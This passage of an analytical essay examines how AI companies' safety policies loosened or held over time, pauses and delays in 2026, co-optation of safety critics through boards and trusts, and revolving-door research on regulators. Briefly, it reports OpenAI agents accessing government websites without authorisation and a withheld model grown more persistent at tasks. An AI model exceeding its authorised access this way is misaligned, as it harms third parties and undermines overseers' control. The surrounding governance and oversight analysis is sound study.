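After readers asked for clarification, Anthropic added in April 2026 that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company has that freedom, whereas the 2023 policy had required Anthropic to pause in certain circumstances, even if its leaders no longer wanted to.

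### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, in which it rated models from low to critical on four kinds of danger and promised not to release any that still rated above medium once protections were in place. In April 2025, the company added that it might adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It said it would first confirm that the overall danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Critics feared that the clause would let the least careful company set the standard.

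The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked dangers. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its other policies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI had also stopped requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models adapted through further training) and had left this out of its list of changes. A staff member who relied on that list would not have known about this change and so could not have objected to it.

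In July 2023 OpenAI also promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured so far, over four years, to a new superalignment team, which would work out how to control AI far more capable than people. *Fortune* reported in May 2024 that the team had never received that share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. If the report is accurate, this was a broken promise rather than normalization, though OpenAI had never published a schedule that outsiders could use to check its progress.

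Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in May 2024, describes dangerous capability levels and the protections that each might require. In February 2025 the company added that its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures, arguing that its precautions would protect society only if others took them too. A company can also depart from a standard in practice while its written policy gets stricter. Google DeepMind later extended the framework to cover harmful manipulation and models that might resist human control. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March, weeks before it published details of its safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments.

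Within seven months, all three companies had said in their policies that their precautions might depend on their rivals'. They may have reached the same conclusion independently, but once one company has such a clause, it is also easier for the next to adopt one. Safety policies were common by then. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

### Pauses and delays in 2026

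After its models misbehaved in 2026, OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cites the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking. OpenAI also began to rewrite its safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company's new monitoring added about 20 per cent in computing overhead.

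The new measures were costly and restrictive, although a critic would expect a company whose standards were slipping to rewrite a rule just as a model approached the rule's limit. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

In September OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, for the second time in three months, after its agents accessed government websites without authorisation (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

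OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. Ideally this documentation would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", so it had not yet committed to producing them. In November it set out more concrete measures. It now trains models without an internet connection and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

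On Vaughan's account, a company would explain away an anomaly and carry on. OpenAI stopped twice, which is evidence against simple normalization. However, the incidents were public and politicians were already paying attention, so stopping may have been the easier choice. What OpenAI decided before starting again also matters. NASA also fixed or explained each problem before the next launch, but made the mistake of accepting a little more damage each time.

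Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company moved more than 100 technical employees from developing more capable models to safety-related projects. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in research meant to make later models more capable.

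Amodei called a six-week delay to a training run "very substantial" in so close a race, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because other research continues in the meantime. That is about 5 to 7 per cent of the six weeks, though Lifland thought the estimate slightly too low.

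The 14-day wait could matter more if Anthropic continued it. Lifland forecasts that this would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a continued 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. Both forecasts rely on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so neither independently confirms the other. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour when he should stop the car.

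The delay could be sincere despite its small effect, since six weeks may improve the company's security even if it barely changes when dangerous models arrive. The delay's cost is also hard to know. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Other news may explain the rise, but an employee who expected any delay to make her poorer would have been wrong that day.

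### Would staff have accepted the changes at the start?

If Marta had seen all of Anthropic's later revisions when she joined in September 2023, she would probably have accepted testing every six months once she heard that the three-month interval led to rushed work. She might have accepted the narrower protection against insiders if the argument for it came with evidence, though she would have asked why the argument came so late.

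She would have had more trouble with the 2026 rewrite. In March 2024 Evan Hubinger described Anthropic's strategy as writing commitments that kept it from contributing to catastrophic risk, then developing models only within them. Anyone who joined on that understanding would have seen a conditional promise to pause as a different bargain. But a careful reader of the 2023 policy could have noticed that it already allowed an exception. Anthropic now says it had always recognised that one company might be unable to provide the strictest protections alone. Judging the company by that account would be fairer if it had said so as clearly in 2023.

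The exception grew in stages. In 2023 it applied to a rogue state, in 2024 to any careless developer, and by 2026 it had become a general condition. An employee who compared each version with the previous one saw a smaller change than Marta would have seen by comparing the first with the last. Normalization works this way, but a company would also revise its policy in stages if its evidence about competitors accumulated slowly. Many of today's employees have never made either comparison because they joined after February 2026 and have only worked under the new policy.

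### What the texts show about their authors' beliefs

A published policy is good evidence of what a company has promised, when it changed the promise and what reason it gave, but not of what anyone there believes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Most employees have no vote. Some may have opposed the rewrite, and others may have thought the original promise unrealistic from the start.

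A looser policy is compatible with growing fear. Hubinger publicly warned of human extinction seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 employee statement that now has 1,386 signatories, says each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which is also Anthropic's reason for the rewrite. Staff could have learned this from experience or absorbed it from their employers, and many may have believed it before they were hired.

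Some safety norms are never written into a policy. Several people who spoke to Dario Amodei in Anthropic's early years, including Dustin Moskovitz, came away believing that the company would not release models that advanced the frontier. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus, which it presented as better than its rivals' best models. Some employees later said that holding back had been a strategic priority at the time, not a commitment. Without a written policy, nobody can establish whether Anthropic changed its position or Amodei's listeners misunderstood him.

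Amodei still says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he has believed since before he founded Anthropic that careful choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else could justify Anthropic's strategy. Both could be right, since people tend to found companies that suit their beliefs. But a promise to stop if the company's beliefs change offers little protection against capture, because capture would prevent them from changing. The 2023 promise also depended on test results, but Anthropic found that people still had to interpret them.

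Internal records would reveal more than the published versions. Vaughan could reconstruct what NASA's engineers thought in 1981 because an official inquiry had collected their memos and test reports, which she compared with what they said afterwards. Under its current policy, Anthropic sends its board internal reviewers' comments along with each risk report. A later investigator with access to those comments could see whether reviewers stopped raising objections or kept raising them and were overruled.

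## Co-optation of critics

OpenAI has given safety researchers seats on its board and a research team of their own, and Anthropic's board consults a trust before it changes the company's safety policy. Such arrangements can give critics influence, but they can also quieten them while the company concedes little. In *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949), the sociologist Philip Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation absorbs new people into its leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence.

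Selznick thought an organisation might share real power with people strong enough to damage it, usually without admitting this in public. He called this informal co-optation. In what he called formal co-optation, an organisation that mainly needs to look legitimate may share the symbols of power and some of the work but keep the decisions. An AI company would be practising the informal kind if it quietly let an outside group block its releases, and the formal kind if it put that group on an advisory council and ignored its advice.

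### The Tennessee Valley Authority

Selznick did his fieldwork in the early 1940s at the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal agency created in 1933 to control floods, generate electricity and improve farming in a poor part of the American South. Private power companies fought it, and many local leaders distrusted federal interference. The TVA's directors promised to work through the valley's existing institutions, an approach they called grass-roots democracy.

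In farming, those institutions were the state agricultural colleges. Harcourt Morgan, one of TVA's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee, and he let the colleges run much of the agency's farm programme. TVA supplied fertiliser and money, while the colleges' county agents dealt with the farmers. The agents were close to the American Farm Bureau Federation, which mostly represented better-off farmers. In return, TVA gained powerful defenders in Congress.

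The bargain also let the people TVA had absorbed to protect itself change its aims. Its agricultural staff took the colleges' side against other federal agencies, including one that helped poor tenant farmers, and the programme neglected Black agricultural colleges. TVA had at first bought wide strips of land around its reservoirs for conservation and public recreation. Its agricultural staff and their allies wanted that land to stay in private hands, and the agency switched to buying as little as it could.

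Ordinary farmers got much less. They joined local associations that helped run fertiliser trials, but the county agents kept most of the control. Selznick used this as his main example of sharing symbols and work without sharing power.

Selznick studied a single agency, so he couldn't show what TVA would have done without the bargain. Morgan also held his opinions before he arrived, so his case looks more like selection than a change of mind. *Power Plays*, a later history published by SUNY Press, explains TVA's early development through political conflict and "ruthless domination". If that is right, some of what Selznick saw as accommodation may have been one faction's victory over another.

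### What 53 protest groups won

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson studied 53 American groups that had challenged those in power between 1800 and 1945, including trade unions and reform movements. He asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate voice for the people it represented, and whether those people won new advantages. Combining the answers gives four possible outcomes, as Giugni (1994) explains in *The outcomes of social movements*.

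| | Won new advantages | Won no new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | Full response: 20 groups | Co-optation: 5 groups |
| **Not accepted** | Pre-emption: 6 groups | Collapse: 22 groups |

Gamson defines co-optation more narrowly than Selznick does, as acceptance without new advantages. It was the rarest outcome, occurring in 5 of the 53 groups. Of the 25 groups that won acceptance, 20 (80 per cent) also won new advantages, compared with 6 of the 28 (21 per cent) that did not win acceptance.

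These figures don't prove that acceptance produced the gains, since a strong group might win both. A group's goals may matter too. According to Giugni, later analyses of the same data found that groups did better if they weren't trying to displace their opponents. A safety group that asks an AI company for more testing may therefore win a hearing and concessions more easily than one that asks the company to stop building advanced models.

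Critics also pointed out that the sample contained many trade unions, and that one group's success could depend on another's. The sociologist Jack Goldstone reanalysed the data and concluded that success depended on national crises, not on a group's organisation or tactics. Gamson and others disputed this. Even if Gamson was right, a safety researcher who joins a company may lack the leverage of a recognised union, which can still call a strike.

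### Does joining an institution tame a movement?

Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist, thought success could make a radical movement cautious. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that every large organisation, however democratic its ideals, comes under the control of a few leaders. His main example was Germany's Social Democratic Party, which called for revolution but employed a large staff of paid officials. These officials depended on the party for their income and status, so they avoided anything that might provoke the state into destroying it.

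In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward studied American movements of the unemployed, industrial workers, civil rights campaigners and welfare recipients. They argued that poor people won most when they caused disruption, for example by striking or rioting. In their account, organisers who tried to build permanent organisations drew energy away from protest and came to rely on politicians and donors, whose support faded once the unrest subsided.

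Other researchers have found that organisation can make gains last. Kenneth Andrews reported in 1997 that Mississippi counties with stronger civil rights organising in the early 1960s later had more Black political participation. Goldstone (2004) treated protest and ordinary politics as complements, since groups in a democracy can use both. Fishman and Everson dispute the assumption that disruption is the main way to win major concessions. They argue that conversation with those in power can also succeed under the right conditions.

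These findings are compatible if disruption can win concessions that only a lasting organisation can defend. For safety insiders, it matters whether they keep a source of power their employer doesn't control, such as skills it can't replace or outside allies who will act on their warnings.

### Co-optation without capture, and capture without co-optation

An organisation can co-opt critics without capturing their judgement. Google hired Timnit Gebru, who had helped to show that commercial face-analysis software made far more errors on darker-skinned women, and she went on to co-lead its team on the ethics of AI. She left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Outsiders can't establish whether Google hired her partly to deflect criticism. If it did, it co-opted her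 without capturing her judgement, because she still saw the problems and has continued to criticise the company.

Conversely, a critic can be captured without being co-opted into a position. Steve Randy Waldman, the blogger who met US Treasury officials, had no role in the Treasury and no share in its decisions. If the meeting softened his judgement for reasons other than what he learned there, that was a mild case of capture.

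Financial capture can lead to cognitive capture. A critic who accepts a seat on a company's board will spend more time with its executives and may come to see the company as partly her own.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors ran the non-profit that controlled the business, and they could dismiss the chief executive. They owed their duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors. Two of them, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to the AI safety community. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which had once funded OpenAI.

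On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it but giving few details. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors resigned and Altman returned. The employees had money at stake in a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion, but many may also have thought the decision unjust or badly explained. Four days after the firing, OpenAI agreed to reinstate Altman, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026).

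The board's decision overrode the company's commercial interests for less than a week. The employees won by threatening to withdraw work that the company couldn't do without, a tactic Piven and Cloward would have recognised. But they used that power to undo a decision by the body meant to restrain the business. The directors had legal authority, but it was of little use without the staff's cooperation.

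It is less clear that the dispute was about safety. An independent review concluded that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, led to the firing. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If so, trust and safety are hard to separate in this case. In 2024 she and McCauley argued that self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, rejected their account, citing the review.

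OpenAI has since given its safety overseers more explicit powers. Under an agreement with California's attorney general in October 2025, its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own thresholds. The committee belongs to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation, which can appoint and remove every director of the business but also owns 26 per cent of it.

Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The chief executive or his designee still first decides whether a model is safe enough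 to release, so the committee's power depends on its willingness to overrule that decision.

### The superalignment team

OpenAI's superalignment team had much less authority. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, led its work on controlling superhuman AI. The team could choose its experiments, but the company's leaders decided which models to release, and the team couldn't overrule decisions made for commercial reasons. It reportedly never received all the computing power OpenAI had promised.

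OpenAI's Superalignment team produced research, including experiments on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the remaining researchers into its wider research effort. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do.

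A critic could call this formal co-optation, since OpenAI gained the prestige of a major safety programme and kept control of its resources. But that implies a motive, and the team's end doesn't prove OpenAI had it. *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* offers the alternative explanation that such a large commitment became too expensive as competition and the cost of AI grew. OpenAI's leaders may have meant the promise when they made it. Leike's resignation also suggests that the team hadn't captured him, whatever its purpose.

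### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic planned its Trust before it had public shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five financially disinterested trustees who would gradually gain the power to choose more of its directors. In the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the outside lawyers who drafted the arrangement called it an innovative way to help AI develop safely. But *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* points out that a supermajority of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

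By October 2026 the Trust could elect four of the seven directors, but one of those four seats was empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. He would therefore have decided the matter if the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it. Filling the vacancy could have given the Trust's directors a majority.

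The listing in November strengthened the founders' position. Anthropic's prospectus gives them 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. The Trust has no vote on those matters. The board's nominating committee can also reject the trustees' choice for one designated seat and let employees decide, according to a TechCrunch report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Many employees own shares, so people with a financial interest could settle a dispute over a director chosen by disinterested trustees.

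Dissolving the Trust now requires the agreement of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). A single founder could therefore stop investors from dissolving it, but the Trust has less protection if the founders themselves want to dissolve it. Roberto Tallarita, a law professor at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model.

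Accounts differ on whether the Trust could stop a release directly. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* report, reports that the Trust can block important decisions under rules that Anthropic hasn't disclosed. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, as saying that the trustees had no authority over day-to-day decisions. A former employee doubted that the Trust had "any meaningful power". The trustees could replace directors who supported a dangerous release, but the release might happen before they did.

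Anthropic's trustees have never publicly overruled its managers, though they may have done so privately. The board had to consult the trustees about the February 2026 rewrite of the company's safety policy. They may have found the reasons for it convincing, or objected and lost. The trustees could also restrain managers without visible conflict, if managers avoid proposing what they expect the trustees to reject.

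The Trust may not co-opt critics at all. Anthropic's founders helped choose the first trustees, who included Christiano, and trustees now choose their own successors. In October 2026 the four in office were a global health expert, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, a national security specialist and the physicist Chris Stubbs, whose appointment Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*. None is known mainly for criticising AI companies, though they may be independent and capable. Respected outsiders can make a company look accountable without raising the objections a committed critic would.

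Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that the Trust was among the most interesting experiments in corporate governance, but also "a gamble of sorts" on its members' character. At the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would not bend to business or political pressure. Eleven days later he announced the delay to the company's next training run. Amodei supported that delay, so it doesn't show whether the trustees could have imposed one against his wishes.

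## The revolving door between government and industry

AI companies can also influence the officials who oversee them, partly because some of those officials used to work for the companies and others may want to. Researchers call the movement of staff between government bodies and the industry they oversee the revolving door. It helps regulators hire people who understand the industry, and companies hire people who understand the rules. Researchers disagree about how it affects officials' decisions.

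### Three predictions

An official who tests AI models for a government institute and would like to work at an AI company one day might go easy on the companies most likely to hire her. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, give the extreme example of Darleen Druyun, a senior US Air Force official who was sentenced to nine months in jail for inflating the price of a contract with Boeing, her future employer. Most favours would be harder to prosecute. De Chiara and Schwarz (2023), in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture*, point out that a bribe requires an explicit agreement, which a whistleblower can expose, whereas officials and companies can learn what they stand to gain from each other by watching how others have behaved.

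If Nadia went easy on a company, that would be financial capture only if the hope of a job there made her think its models were safer. Knowingly softening a report would not qualify.

But the same ambition could make Nadia tougher. If companies hire officials for their skill, she can best demonstrate hers by finding a serious flaw that everyone else missed. She may also gain from strict or complicated rules, because companies will pay more for someone who understands them. Economists call this the human capital or "regulatory schooling" hypothesis.

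If Nadia came from an AI company, she may also have brought its outlook with her. She might then be lenient towards the whole industry even if she never wanted to go back.

Cohen's 1986 study of votes by members of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone companies, bears on all of these predictions. Commissioners whom the industry later hired had supported it less than their colleagues did, according to Emery and Faccio's 2021 draft. That fits the idea that being tough on an industry helps regulators get jobs in it. However, commissioners who went on to work in the industry became more supportive of it in their final year, when a new job was presumably on their minds, according to Lucca, Seru and Trebbi's *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). Cohen also found that earlier industry work did little to explain how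 commissioners voted, although Gormley had reached the opposite conclusion about the same agency in 1979.

### Evidence that toughness pays

deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014), in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?*, traced the careers of 336 trial lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock market. The lawyers had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later left for private law firms, where they might defend clients against the SEC.

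The researchers measured toughness by how much money the SEC collected, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally. In cases that involved damages, lawyers who later joined law firms won more than those who didn't. The difference was clearest for lawyers who joined firms that often fought the SEC. Lawyers whose future firm was at the 75th percentile for such work brought in 28 per cent more in damages than those whose future firm was at the median. Their cases were also 6.8 per cent more likely to lead to criminal proceedings and 7.4 per cent more likely to name the chief executive.

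On some measures, however, SEC lawyers who later joined these specialist firms were less aggressive if they worked in Washington, near the agency's leaders, or if their future firm already employed many former SEC staff. Those firms may have wanted contacts more than courtroom skill.

The study covers only cases in which the SEC filed charges, so it would miss a lawyer who did a company a favour by dropping an investigation. Michael Smallberg, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, made this objection in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*, saying his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to test for this by looking at cases with heavy press coverage, which would be hard to drop quietly. Lawyers who wanted to do favours in these cases should have had to show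 leniency in some other way. The outcomes were no different, but this is only indirect evidence that lawyers weren't dropping other cases as favours.

Lucca and colleagues studied bank regulators, using about 34,000 careers listed on a professional networking website. More regulators moved to private jobs in periods and states with more severe enforcement, the opposite of what would be expected if banks rewarded leniency. But the officials who left may not have been the strict ones, and banks in trouble with regulators need staff who know the rules. Lucca and colleagues call this evidence naive "to some extent" and say it can't rule out favours in individual cases.

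Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, studied the hiring of former regulators by American financial firms from 2001 to 2015. In the quarter after a firm hired a former regulator as an executive or director, the firm-specific volatility of its share price was about 7.5 per cent below average. Firms also borrowed less. There was little sign of lighter enforcement or lower fines in the two years before or after the appointment. This suggests that firms wanted help managing risk, perhaps because a regulator had told them to get it. Shive and Forster concluded that any trading of favours was "not flagrant", but they could see only enforcement that agencies had made public.

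Former officials may cost the public money after they leave even if they did nothing wrong in office. Emery and Faccio found that companies were more likely to win government contracts after hiring a senior person straight from the relevant agency. The companies also became more than twice as likely to renegotiate their contracts, at the government's expense. In their 2021 draft, which used a different sample, they had found that such companies renegotiated less often, so the renegotiation result may not be robust.

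### Evidence of favours to future employers

The most detailed evidence that officials favour future employers comes from the US patent office. Many of the examiners who decide whether to grant patents leave after a few years for law firms that file applications for inventors. *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) linked more than a million applications to the examiners who handled them and the firms that later hired those examiners. Examiners who left granted 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more patents to their future employers. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical field, so examiners could not have produced this pattern by choosing easy applications.

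The patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that they were of lower quality. That makes it less likely that examiners simply admired firms that filed good applications and later went to work for them. Examiners who left also had grant rates 6.2 to 11 per cent higher for other firms in their future employer's postcode, where they might have hoped to work too. The favouritism towards future employers was strongest in years when firms were hiring and weaker in recessions.

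Tabakovic and Wollmann also recorded where the examiners had gone to university, because people often look for work near there. Examiners who later left the office granted more patents to firms near their old universities, while examiners who stayed did not. This pattern is hard to explain unless the hope of a job affected their decisions, though it doesn't show whether they knew they were being lenient. The researchers stress that unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern in the data as an explicit deal.

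Credit-rating analysts, who judge how likely companies are to repay their debts, often leave to work for companies they have rated. *Revolving doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings with those of other agencies. It found that the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before changing jobs, but found no evidence that they did the same for other companies. According to Tabakovic and Wollmann, the effect was modest, at roughly a tenth of a standard deviation in the ratings.

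Kempf's study of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's found that investment banks were more likely to hire accurate analysts than lenient ones, but that an analyst who had been lenient towards a particular bank was more likely to get a job there. According to ProMarket's *Revolving Doors in the Private Sector*, Kempf argues that analysts rarely rate a future employer, so the bias affects few ratings.

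A more recent study, *From Prosecutor to Partner* (Miller and Curry, 2026), examined 1,053 federal prosecutors who handled corporate crime cases between 2001 and mid-2025. Of these, 460 went straight into private practice. Their cases had a 37 per cent chance of a lenient outcome, compared with 30 per cent for other prosecutors' cases. An outcome counted as lenient if the prosecutor dropped the case or made a deal that spared the company a conviction. Chief prosecutors do not assign cases at random, and Miller and Curry don't claim to have shown that career plans caused the difference.

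Miller and Curry mention "anticipatory socialization", in which people adopt the outlook of a group they hope to join. A prosecutor who thinks of herself as a future defence lawyer might sincerely come to find harsh penalties for companies unreasonable, in which case the industry would have culturally captured her before she entered it.

### Officials who came from industry

There is less evidence about officials who bring an industry's outlook with them. In 195 pairings of lawyers and cases where the lawyer's earlier career was known, deHaan and colleagues found no systematic difference between the cases of lawyers who had come from private firms and those of other lawyers. Cohen also found that an industry background made little difference to decisions, but Gormley found that it mattered. A survey of Dutch financial supervisors found that those who had spent longer in the industry identified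 with it more, but it didn't measure whether they were lenient.

A shared outlook might affect decisions that these studies didn't cover. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), they were concerned that the heads of the SEC's divisions may be open to cultural bias. An article in ProMarket suggests that SEC lawyers could absorb defence lawyers' hostility to private lawsuits because they deal with defence lawyers constantly and almost never meet the lawyers who bring those suits. Both are plausible arguments about how bias could arise, but they don't measure it.

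Asking officials whether they are captured doesn't settle whether they are, either. Consultants interviewed regulators and finance executives for *Corrupt or Collaborative?* (Cherry and Dannhauser, 2016), and most interviewees thought that people exaggerated the problem. They had an interest in saying so, and a culturally captured official would sincerely believe it.

### Why the results differ

The studies partly disagree because they make different comparisons. Suppose Nadia works at an institute where the officials who stay recommend delaying 30 per cent of the models they test. She tests equal numbers of models from ten companies, and recommends delaying 40 per cent of the models from nine of them but only 20 per cent of those from the tenth, which later hires her. Her overall rate is 38 per cent, so a researcher who compared her with her colleagues would be right to call her tough. One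 who compared how she treated the ten companies would also be right to call her lenient towards the tenth.

The studies of SEC lawyers and bank regulators mostly use the first kind of comparison, while those of patent examiners and credit analysts use the second. Kempf's findings show that both patterns can exist in the same group.

The future employer's interests also matter. A patent firm benefits directly when an examiner grants its clients' applications. An SEC lawyer, however, usually moves to a law firm rather than to the company she accused, and a firm that sells legal defence has little reason to resent a tough opponent. Strict enforcement may even bring the firm more clients.

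Officials may also be tougher when more people can see their work. Rival firms can read about a large penalty and want to hire the lawyer who won it. At the patent office, letters to a firm prominently show the examiner's name, while supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. The firm can therefore recognise a favour that few others would notice. Credit ratings are public and investors can compare them across agencies, which may be why the effect was small for ratings.

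The prosecutors' behaviour is harder to explain. They also faced law firms in prominent cases, but those who later joined private practice were more lenient. Miller and Curry suggest that large firms value a reputation for being reasonable, and prosecutors negotiate many of their deals in private. But SEC lawyers also settled 93 per cent of their cases, so privacy alone can't explain the difference.

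### How companies influence AI policy

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with AI policy experts, mostly in the United States, held in January and February 2024. The researchers didn't approach anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Most of the experts did not think the industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared that companies would secure weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept out competitors.

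Some experts said the revolving door was not yet a major issue. Others expected it to grow once governments regulated AI, because few leading specialists were independent of the industry and companies would compete to hire the people who had written the rules. One thought it might reach the scale seen in the defence sector. Two mentioned Cédric O, a former senior French official known for criticising technology companies. After co-founding the French AI company Mistral, he lobbied for a provision in the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. His new interests may have changed his mind, but the example alone can't show that, since he may also have learned more about how the rules would affect a small company.

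The experts emphasized other kinds of influence more. They mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, in 15 of the 17 interviews, and lobbying and similar advocacy in 13. Seven mentioned the status of technology executives and engineers, which resembles Kwak's account of bank regulators. But none suggested that regulators identified with the AI industry, as Kwak thought some had with finance. These were early impressions, since governments had barely begun to regulate general-purpose AI. Wei and colleagues also measured what experts noticed rather than what changed officials' decisions.

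Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, listed 27 ways companies might capture regulation and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of laws on matters such as privacy, copyright and competition. The argument that regulation stifles innovation often appeared in the articles as a justification for such conduct.

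Birhane and colleagues call the problem an emergency, but their count, which is based on news reports, can't establish how serious it is. It includes companies breaking copyright law, which doesn't necessarily involve influencing a regulator. It also tends to miss conduct that journalists can't see, so an official who quietly softens a report in the hope of a job would rarely be counted.

### Staff at government AI institutes

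Several prominent people besides Jade Leung have moved between AI companies and government institutes. Geoffrey Irving joined the UK AI Security Institute from Google DeepMind, and Paul Christiano became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, after serving as an Anthropic trustee. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025. These examples show that people move in both directions, but not how many do or whether moving affects their work.

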